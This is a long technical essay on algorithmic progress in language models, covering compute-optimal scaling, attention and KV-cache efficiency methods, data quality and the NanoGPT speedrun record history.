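The older rule was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for all their models. A training run normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments as it nears its end, which lowers the loss. A model measured partway through had not yet reached this phase, so its loss was higher than that of a run planned to stop at that point. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters. This made the error hard to see in their experiments, but it wasted a lot of compute at the scale of GPT-3.

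The scaling law from the 2024 study of long-run progress shows what Gopher lost. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the law gives

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (after rounding)

The three terms are the irreducible error, the error from limited model size and the error from limited data. Gopher's data term was five times its size term, so extra text would have improved the model far more than extra parameters. By the same equation, a well-balanced model would have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues likewise estimated the compute saving at 2x to 4x for the largest models of the time.

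Developers have since exceeded Chinchilla's ratio. Beck and colleagues say it is common to train smaller models on far more than the roughly 22 tokens per parameter that minimize training compute, because small models are cheaper and faster to use.

### Rebuilding ten years of progress from its parts

Gundlach's group at MIT published its study in November 2025 and has since revised it. The researchers wanted to identify which innovations produced the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

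| Component | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which rescales numbers inside the network | from after each layer to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer, which adjusts the parameters | from SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Encoding of word order | from sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | from GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Schedule for the size of adjustments | between three common types | under 1.05x |

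No single change improved efficiency by as much as 2x, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer that reversed four of the modern choices at once. The product of the four separate gains was 3.55x, but the modern transformer was only 1.33x more efficient than the Retro version when they measured it. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

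The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage. Replacing just one component of a model likewise exaggerates that component's benefit, because developers chose the components to work together. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives the modern transformer a gain of 2.7x over the Retro version and 5.9x over the LSTM, both still well below the product. This weakens the premise that efficiency gains multiply, at least for small changes that researchers have tested separately.

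The team next compared the designs at different scales. It trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's reducible loss but 14% of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By these curves, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

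The Retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Later refinements therefore seem to have brought a roughly constant gain at every scale, while the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grew with scale.

To rebuild the historical record, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to a transformer following Kaplan's rule improved efficiency 352x, moving to Chinchilla's rule added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x. Because the calculation multiplies the gains, the researchers measured each share on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and Chinchilla make up 88%. The 22,000x gain they set out to explain is still 6.5 times larger than their total. They suggest better data,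 better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations as possible sources of the difference.

The figures for large models are extrapolations, and trends in small models can mislead, as Kaplan's rule did. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves must still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930x in the abstract for a 2026 conference, about twice the figure in the revised paper.

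The experiments may have understated or overstated the gap between transformers and LSTMs. They used passages of only 128 tokens, which gives a transformer little chance to use distant text, so the real gap may be wider. But researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow it. The claim that two changes account for most of the traceable progress is more secure than any of the totals, because it held throughout the researchers' own sensitivity tests.

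It could even be an understatement. The 2.6x for everything else includes 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies that found larger gains from these designs, 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gains grew with compute.

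### Why the rate depends on the comparison

If an idea becomes more valuable with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method an analyst uses for comparison. The following table uses invented figures to illustrate Byrnes's thought experiment, in which a developer adopts a new design in year 1 and afterwards only trains larger models.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute the old design would need | Gain over the old design | Gain over the year-1 design |
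|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10x | 1x |
| 2 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | 20x | 1x |
| 3 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 | 40x | 1x |

An analyst can correctly report that efficiency doubles every year if they compare each model with the old design, or that there is no progress at all if they use the year-1 design.

Gundlach and colleagues give a real version of the example. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows at the historical rate. The series' efficiency rises about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them is a constant 2x.

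The first rate holds only while compute keeps growing. The researchers estimate that at a fixed 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress may total only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. Large developers gained far more from the same published ideas than small ones did. The best current method is the useful baseline for predicting how soon the best models will improve, because a high rate measured against LSTMs is no evidence of future gains over today's transformers.

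### Ideas found early and ideas found late

If researchers find a scale-dependent idea while training runs are small, it saves little at first and more each year as budgets grow, so progress looks steady on a chart. If they find the same idea after companies have built large clusters, the full saving is available in the next training run.

The transformer is the main example of an early find, but its effect was partly sudden. For English-to-French translation, Vaswani and colleagues' larger model used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP in training. The two best earlier single models had used five to six and a half times as much, and ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, 35 to 52 times as much. The transformer outscored all of them. For English to German, a smaller version trained in twelve hours on eight chips beat an ensemble that had used 23 times its compute.

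Estimates of the transformer's immediate gain in language modelling vary widely. Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2x in the March 2024 version of their study, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. Gundlach's group attributes a figure of 60x to that study and gets 77x by extrapolating its own curves to 2017 compute. If effective compute was growing about 11x a year, from 4.1x in compute and 2.7x in efficiency, a 7.2x gain was worth about ten months of progress and a 77x gain about 22 months. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because the 2.7x already includes part of the transformer's effect.

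So there was probably a real jump in 2017, among models that were tiny by later standards. By the extrapolated curves, the advantage then grew gradually, from 77x in 2017 to more than 1,000x in 2023, and developers obtained the increase only by paying for larger training runs. At 63% a year, this growth would make up about half of the yearly efficiency gain in the 2024 study, on a logarithmic scale.

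Suppose nobody had found the transformer until 2023, but companies had still built clusters for training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same curves, switching to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule would have brought an immediate 352x gain, or about 29 months of progress at 11x a year. With Chinchilla's rule as well, the gain would have been about 1,300x, or 36 months. Forethought illustrates the general case with an idea that gives a 3x gain if found today and 100x if found later, when developers have more compute. At the more recent growth rate of 25x a year, a 3x gain brings a capability forward by four months and a 100x gain by 17 months.

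One weakness of the imagined history is that companies might never have built such clusters for LSTMs, which improve less with each increase in compute. That objection does not apply to a future successor to the transformer, because the clusters already exist. Their unused potential before the successor was found would be an overhang.

But large budgets also make good ideas easier to notice. Forethought argues that even a very poor implementation of the transformer would stand out in 2026, since it might still beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x. An idea that brings enormous gains at current scale should therefore not go unnoticed for long. Gundlach's group, however, raises the possibility that some methods perform worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. Only a developer willing to spend heavily on such a method after it had failed early tests would discover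 its advantage.

Kaplan's rule for dividing a training budget between model size and text appeared in January 2020. Hoffmann's team published a correction in March 2022, after several companies had trained very large models on too little text. Well-funded laboratories missed this costly error for about two years, although finding it required no new invention.

The correction brought an immediate benefit. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0% with the same training compute. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 figure more than a year early. At the pace the forecasters expected, its 7.6-point lead over Gopher equaled about 14 months of progress. That probably overstates the effect of the correction, because Gopher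 had already beaten the June 2022 forecast without it, and Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and a slightly different mix of data. The estimated 4x saving in compute corresponds to about seven months of growth at 11x a year.

If the correction had come later, it could have brought a larger jump. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly would have used 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, 14 times as much at Gopher's scale and about 46 times as much at 10^25 FLOP. But developers did not follow the rule exactly. At Gopher's budget, it called for a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on only 120 billion tokens, and DeepMind chose a much smaller model and more text. Such departures kept the actual efficiency loss to about 4x.

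A late discovery can take effect at once only if developers already have everything else it requires. Chinchilla could improve on Gopher in one training run partly because DeepMind already had the text it needed, nearly five times as much as Gopher needed. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a properly balanced model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens.

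## More compact memory and attention, 2019 to 2026

A transformer keeps every earlier token available, which helps it use distant text but means that long texts take a lot of memory and computation. Since 2019, researchers have found many ways to make attention use less of both, and people who expect better architectures to bring human-level AI early often have these improvements in mind. The savings on long texts have been very large, with one company cutting the memory its models need per token more than 400-fold. Training efficiency has improved much less, by 2x or less in the most thorough controlled comparison.

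### How attention works and what it costs

When a transformer processes the word "it" in "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", each layer uses three learned matrices to produce each word's query, key and value. The model then compares the query for "it" with the keys of the earlier words. In a simplified example with only three of those words, the scores might be 2 for "trophy", 1 for "suitcase" and 0 for "because". Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The output for "it" is the weighted average of the three values, so it mostly contains information about the trophy.

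Each layer runs many copies of this process in parallel, called heads, each with different matrices. A token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per head. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000 tokens.

In short texts, the comparisons are a small part of the total computation. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a head size of 128 (each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers) has about 70 billion parameters and needs about 140 billion FLOP per token for everything except the comparisons. Each earlier token adds 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 FLOP, or about 2.6 million. Attention therefore takes as much computation as the rest of the model after about 53,000 tokens, and 19 times as much after a million.

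FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, makes attention faster without changing the result, apart from rounding. A simple program calculates a table of all the scores for a head, writes it to the chip's main memory and reads it back for the softmax. For 100,000 tokens, the table has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 GB for one head in one layer. FlashAttention instead works through the keys and values in blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast internal memory, so the chip never stores the full table. For each query, it keeps a running total of the weights and a running weighted sum of the values, then divides the sum by the total at the end.

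According to Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, FlashAttention made some training setups about three times faster and sped up others by less. The benefit depends on the share of a run's time spent on attention. If that share is 30%, making attention three times faster shortens the run by 20%. FlashAttention does not reduce the number of FLOP, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP does not include the speedup.

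### Storing a key and a value for every token

A transformer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens to generate each new one. These never change, because they don't depend on later tokens, so the model can calculate them once and store them in a key-value (KV) cache. Without the cache, writing 1,000 tokens after a 100,000-token document would mean processing about 100 million tokens instead of 101,000.

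The size of the cache is

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. With 80 layers, 64 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up 262 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so storing them for one user's document that long would fill more than three H100s, not counting the model.

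The cache also slows the model down. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) explain in *GQA* that the chips must reload the model's weights and all the stored keys and values for every new token, which makes memory speed a severe bottleneck. For a 1,000-token answer about the 100,000-token document, the chips would have to move about 262 TB of cached data.

### Smaller entries

Noam Shazeer proposed the first remedy, multi-query attention, in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019). Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In the example, this shrinks the cache 64-fold, from 262 GB to 4.1 GB. However, models with multi-query attention performed worse than the original design on texts of the same length.

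Ainslie and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention, which divides the heads into groups that each share keys and values. With 8 groups, the example needs 33 GB. Quality was close to that of the original design, and speed was close to that of multi-query attention. Developers could also convert an existing model using 5% of its original pretraining compute.

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced latent attention. For each token, a layer stores one short list of numbers, from which every head can derive its own keys and values. In the example, the full design stores 16,384 numbers per token in each layer, and the version with 8 groups stores 2,048. A shared list of 512 numbers would reduce the cache to 8.2 GB. This requires some extra arithmetic, because each head has to work with a longer list than its own 128 numbers, but it is usually worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck.

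Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention shrink the cache entries, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text length.

### Fewer entries

Sparse attention reduces the comparisons by using only part of the text for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version in which some layers merge the stored entries of every few neighbouring tokens into one. A small indexer, which needs little compute, then scores all the merged entries against the current query, and the model applies normal attention only to those with the highest scores. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the merged entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens in full, since these usually matter most.

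With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, although it uses more parameters for each token. DeepSeek says the V4 models need about 2% of the cache that a common grouped-query design would need.

The indexer still scores the whole text, so some of the computation grows with length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the company reduced that computation too. In the half of the network that writes text, one layer scans everything and picks out a pool of, for example, 16,384 positions. Later layers that make their own selection then search only this pool, and each chooses 512 entries. Many layers also share one cache, and the model stores the main entries with about 4 bits per number. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens. Lengthening the text from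 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per new token by only a quarter, if operations on less precise numbers count for less.

The selection may miss something important. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, proves that a single layer of sparse attention is weaker than a single layer of full attention at finding two numbers with a given sum, which is hard to do without comparing every number with every other. Real models have dozens of layers and most text does not require such comparisons, so the proof does not show how much quality models lose in practice by using sparse attention.

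### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention removes the growing cache. Without the softmax, the output for a query *q* is the sum of (*q* · *k*)*v* over all earlier keys *k* and values *v*. A model can get the same result by adding each product *vk*ᵀ to a single matrix *S* as the tokens arrive, then calculating *Sq*. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, so the work per token is constant. This design returns to recurrent networks, but in a form that chips can train in parallel, like the redesigned LSTM that Beck and colleagues tested.

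But a matrix of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited number of facts without mixing them up. To use the space better, newer versions look up what the matrix already returns for a key before storing a value, then write only the difference. They also let old content fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each feature of the keys its own rate of fading, so the model can keep some information while clearing out the rest.

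Linear attention is still weak at exact recall. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that it performs about as well as ordinary attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving specific information from a text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says that this kind of limitation held back its use in commercial systems, where tasks such as code completion depend on picking out exact tokens.

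Most developers therefore combine the two in hybrid models, where most layers use linear attention and a few use full attention to retrieve details. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that three to six linear layers for each full layer gave a good balance between memory and quality. Its models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and processed only 4,096 tokens at a time, but much larger models have since used similar ratios. The full layers seem hard to replace. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* shows that even exponentially more linear layers do little to make up for missing full layers.

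For the 80-layer example, the methods compare as follows.

| Design | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Does it reduce the comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 64 key-value heads | 262 GB | No |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 33 GB | No |
| Latent, 512 numbers per layer | 8.2 GB | No |
| Multi-query, 1 key-value head | 4.1 GB | No |
| Latent, four tokens merged into one entry | 2.0 GB | Yes, by three quarters or more |
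| Hybrid, latent attention in 20 of 80 layers | 2.0 GB plus a small fixed memory | Yes, by about three quarters |

### What the open models of 2026 use

The leading American companies do not publish their attention designs, but the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually do. These published designs differ widely.

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to SGLang, which makes software for running such models, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention and 24 use latent attention, so only about a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows as the text gets longer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three linear attention layers for each layer of full attention (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). DeepSeek has kept attention in every layer and made it sparse.

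*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the largest open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and uses a much older method, grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads, in all 61 layers. By the formula, this takes about 250 KB per token at 2 bytes per number, some 280 times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yet in a November 2026 comparison with four open models from around the same time, most of them larger, it came first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks. It also accepts texts of about 500,000 tokens. A developer can evidently build a competitive model without the newest attention methods if it is willing to use more memory.

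### Comparisons at equal training compute

Reducing the computation needed for comparisons saves little in pretraining, because most pretraining uses fairly short passages. K2-Horizon's developers used passages of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the comparisons make up about 7% of the computation in the 70-billion-parameter example, so even eliminating them would hardly reduce the total. A new design can improve training efficiency substantially only if the model learns more from each token.

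Hybrids do seem to learn more. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the most thorough test, which compared two models with about 7 billion parameters. The older one, Olmo 3, used attention limited to recent tokens in three quarters of its layers. For the hybrid, the researchers replaced those layers with linear attention and kept nearly everything else the same. Each training run took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 250,000 times as much as any run in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

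The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, the test of exam-like questions, with 49% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of 1.5x and 2.0x. With effective compute growing 25x a year, they bring a capability forward by about 1.6 and 2.5 months. These gains are too small to count as a jump, because ordinary efficiency progress delivers more in six months.

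Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models to see whether the advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. They projected that the hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The evidence for that increase is weak, because the exponents of the two scaling laws were statistically indistinguishable, which is consistent with a constant advantage. At 10^22 FLOP, the projected difference in loss was 0.042 in the hybrid's favour, but the 95% interval ran from 0.14 in its favour to 0.06 against it. The clearest finding was that the hybrid uses data more efficiently.

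Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems, related to working out what a computer program does, that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They suggest that if ordinary text contains many small tasks of this sort, a more versatile design would learn more of them from the same data. This explanation is plausible, but they do not show that those tasks account for the higher MMLU score.

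Two Chinese teams had already found similar advantages. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a hybrid with 48 billion parameters and a version with latent attention in every layer. The hybrid scored higher on every task they evaluated. *Every Attention Matters* fitted curves of loss against training compute and found that hybrids had lower loss throughout. Designs with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at large compute budgets.

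Figures for finished products are harder to interpret because they combine the effects of several changes. Moonshot, which publishes its models under the Kimi brand, reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier (Kimi, 2026). That gain includes the effects of the new attention, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture-of-experts design, and better training and data. Even so, it is smaller than the 3x to 6x that the field normally gains in a year.

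DeepSeek's efficiency improved faster with its latest model, V4.1-Flash. According to the company, the model matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding before post-training. It used between a third and a half as much training compute, by the usual estimate from model size and data. DeepSeek published its reports on the two models three months apart. But it also changed the training data and several other parts of the design, and it attributes part of the improvement to better data.

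### What cheaper long texts make possible

The main benefit comes after pretraining. Models that reason at length before answering can write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, and agents that work for hours accumulate even longer records. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, which DeepSeek regards as a fundamental limit on both. With 1 TB of memory for caches, an operator could keep eight agents with 500,000-token histories in memory at K2-Horizon's 250 KB per token, or more than 2,000 at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes.

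Storing the cache matters too, because an agent sends its whole history to the model again at each step. If the operator has kept the cache, the model processes only the new tokens. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens for K3, but $0.30 for those already in the cache, and reports that over 90% of the input in coding work is cached. At exactly 90%, the average price is $0.57, less than a fifth of the full price. With a smaller cache, operators can afford to keep more histories for longer.

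These savings depend on the length of the text. *Kimi Linear* reports up to six times as many tokens per second as full latent attention, but only at a million tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention is faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens. An evaluation that uses short passages would therefore show almost no benefit. Most studies of training efficiency also do not count the resources needed to run a model.

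Hybrids can be better at long texts as well as more efficient. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 with 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, when both used the same method to adapt to long texts. A different method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. With 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored slightly higher than the hybrid.

The formula for months saved counts training compute, so it doesn't easily capture these gains. If a dangerous capability depends on long, uninterrupted work, more efficient attention could make it possible without any change in pretraining loss. More efficient text generation also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which models produce huge numbers of long attempts. A forecaster who tracks only training efficiency would miss both effects.

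### A real barrier, removed in steps

As Byrnes understands it, the original transformer's memory demands would have left chips almost idle on all but fairly short texts. He thinks the methods that made long texts practical are very important, but he cannot put a number on their effect. He doubts that they could explain a gain of more than 100x in Amodei's estimates, though he does not rule it out.

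In the worked example, the original design needs 2.6 TB of memory for a million tokens, which would fill 33 H100 chips for one user. Grouped-query attention cuts that to about four chips and latent attention to about one. This suggests that by 2024 published methods had already removed the barrier to a single very long run on ordinary hardware. Later savings mostly determine how many such runs an operator can handle at once.

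Each method also has a limit. A layer needs at least one key-value head, and a number takes up at least one bit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation with a million tokens of text than with 4,000, so removing that increase would save at most 20%. The same methods therefore cannot reduce computation another hundredfold.

Cache memory per token, however, fell abruptly in 2026. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash needs 437 times less cache per token than its first language model, from late 2023. The company's published ratios imply that it shrank by only about 8x in the two years up to V3.2, and by more than 50x in roughly the following year.

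Capability did not make a comparable jump, because memory was only one of several constraints and the others remained. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro, which needs a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, was still about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

New attention methods can nevertheless spread quickly. Moonshot published its hybrid design in October 2025 with a model of 48 billion parameters. Nine months later it released K3, which Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes as essentially a scaled-up production version of that model. Because Moonshot had published the method instead of keeping it secret, outsiders who read the first paper had nine months' notice.

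Converting an existing model can be faster still. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) covers ways to turn a finished transformer into a hybrid by choosing which layers keep full attention, then training the model further to recover its performance. If this takes as little as 5% of the pretraining compute, as Ainslie and colleagues' conversion did, a developer whose pretraining run took 100 days could convert the model on the same chips in five days.

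## Better data and many small improvements, 2019 to 2025

The new attention designs made training at most about twice as efficient, which is less than a normal year's gain. Much of the other progress since 2019 seems to have come from better training text and many small changes to training methods. In the best public record of such changes, 81 successive improvements made one small model 33 times faster to train, and the largest gave a speedup of less than 1.5x.

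### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared the value of data and methods in an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published recipe (a network design with its optimizer and settings). The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of dataset and recipe with about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and measured how scores rose with compute up to 10^19 FLOP.

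The study compared the models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would not have been a fair measure because the models had learned from different text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x from better data and 3.7x from better recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data made up about two thirds of the combined gain.

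The product of the two gains is 44x, but the newest recipe on the newest data improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. Both findings can be true because points that add up translate into compute savings that multiply only if every tenfold increase in compute brings the same number of points, which is not guaranteed for benchmark scores.

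The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets start from a crawl of the whole web, and some use a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. But models trained on The Pile, a later dataset that added patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because the test questions are mostly in ordinary English.

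The experiment's main weakness is its small scale. Grok 4's training run used about 50 million times as much compute as the experiment's largest run. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and poor text. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times. Recipes probably matter more at scale, since many innovations are meant to stop very large runs from failing and save no compute in small ones.

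Some evidence suggests that data still matters well above 10^19 FLOP. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) announced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 24 points higher on MMLU than the version released that February. The main changes Ai2 describes in the training text are more varied sources and more precise filtering, although other changes may also have contributed to the score. Training such a model takes thousands of times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, but far less than training a leading model.

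The experiment also covers only public methods. It leaves out text written by paid experts, text generated by other models, and anything the leading companies keep secret. Its figure of 1.57x a year therefore does not measure progress at those companies. Filtering also has a limit, because most of these datasets are selected from the same web crawl.

### GPT-2 for $73

A second comparison measures the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, a short program for training small language models. Willison (2026) quotes his figures from January 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, for about $43,000. A model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year. In *Beating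 GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the fall to hardware, software, algorithms and data together, and he thinks further savings are likely.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes offers a tentative split.

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.29x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x |
| Tuning software to the hardware | 2.5x | 1.14x |
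| Better data | 8x | 1.35x |
| All four | 600x | 2.5x |

Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to see whether his low estimate of algorithmic progress could fit Karpathy's result, so they show only that it can. Still, data contributes more than algorithms in his figures, as it does in Patel and Han's experiment. Excluding hardware gains, the saving is 100x, or 1.9x a year.

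Hans Gundlach reaches somewhat different figures in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). He estimates that the price of a FLOP had fallen about tenfold by 2024, which would leave less of the total saving to be explained by everything else. He also questions what "better data" means. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting roughly ten passes over the same text. Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on a test of common sense after training on under 10 billion tokens, and his copy of the largest needed under 30 billion. Much of that saving came from using more distinct text and repeating it less. Gundlach puts the effect of text quality alone at 2x to 4x.

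Nanochat shows how cheaply a later developer can reproduce a seven-year-old capability. It reached its result in one three-hour run because other people had spent years finding the improvements it used, many of which were found in a public contest.

### Eighty-two records for one small model

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. They may change almost anything except the training text, so the contest measures improvements in methods rather than data. The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By April 2026 the record was under 84 seconds. In June, according to Wang (2026), an AI research system from the company Recursive lowered it to 77 seconds.

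*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's home page, lists the time of each record. Adjusted for a change in the timing rules, the first 40 improvements, up to October 2025, break down as follows.

| Size of the step | Number of steps | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x to 1.47x | 5 | 5.0x |
| 1.10x to 1.25x | 4 | 1.6x |
| 1.05x to 1.10x | 9 | 1.8x |
| 1.01x to 1.05x | 12 | 1.3x |
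| Under 1.01x | 10 | 1.05x |

The gains were very uneven. Five steps, all in the first six months, supplied just over half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, but none of them reached Amodei's "medium" size of 2x. The largest, in October 2024, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes and combined at least four separate changes to the network. With effective compute growing 25x a year, this 1.47x gain equals about six weeks of that growth.

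The most original of the five was Muon, an optimizer. After each batch of text, a training procedure calculates how to change each matrix of parameters. This change is usually much larger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes it roughly equal in all of them. Muon sped up training by a factor of 1.26, and developers later adopted it for much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Another of the five required no new idea from the contestants, one of whom cut training time by 30% by switching to a newly released software library for attention.

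METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI model to help sort the first 77 records by the source of their techniques. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6x. Progress was very fast at first partly because contestants spent the first eight months mostly catching up with years of published research. Gundlach therefore spreads the speedrun's 30x gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6x a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP, because the starting program already ran efficiently on its chips.

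Progress slowed after that. The record reached 3 minutes in January 2025 and stayed close to it until July, and a reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) recalled thinking the contest had run out of improvements. Contestants then cut the time by another 20%, mostly through changes that each saved a few seconds or less. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) reported that training time had fallen 57% since the nineteenth record, with no single step cutting it by more than 8%. That is a speedup of roughly 2x a year, compared with 15x in the first eight months.

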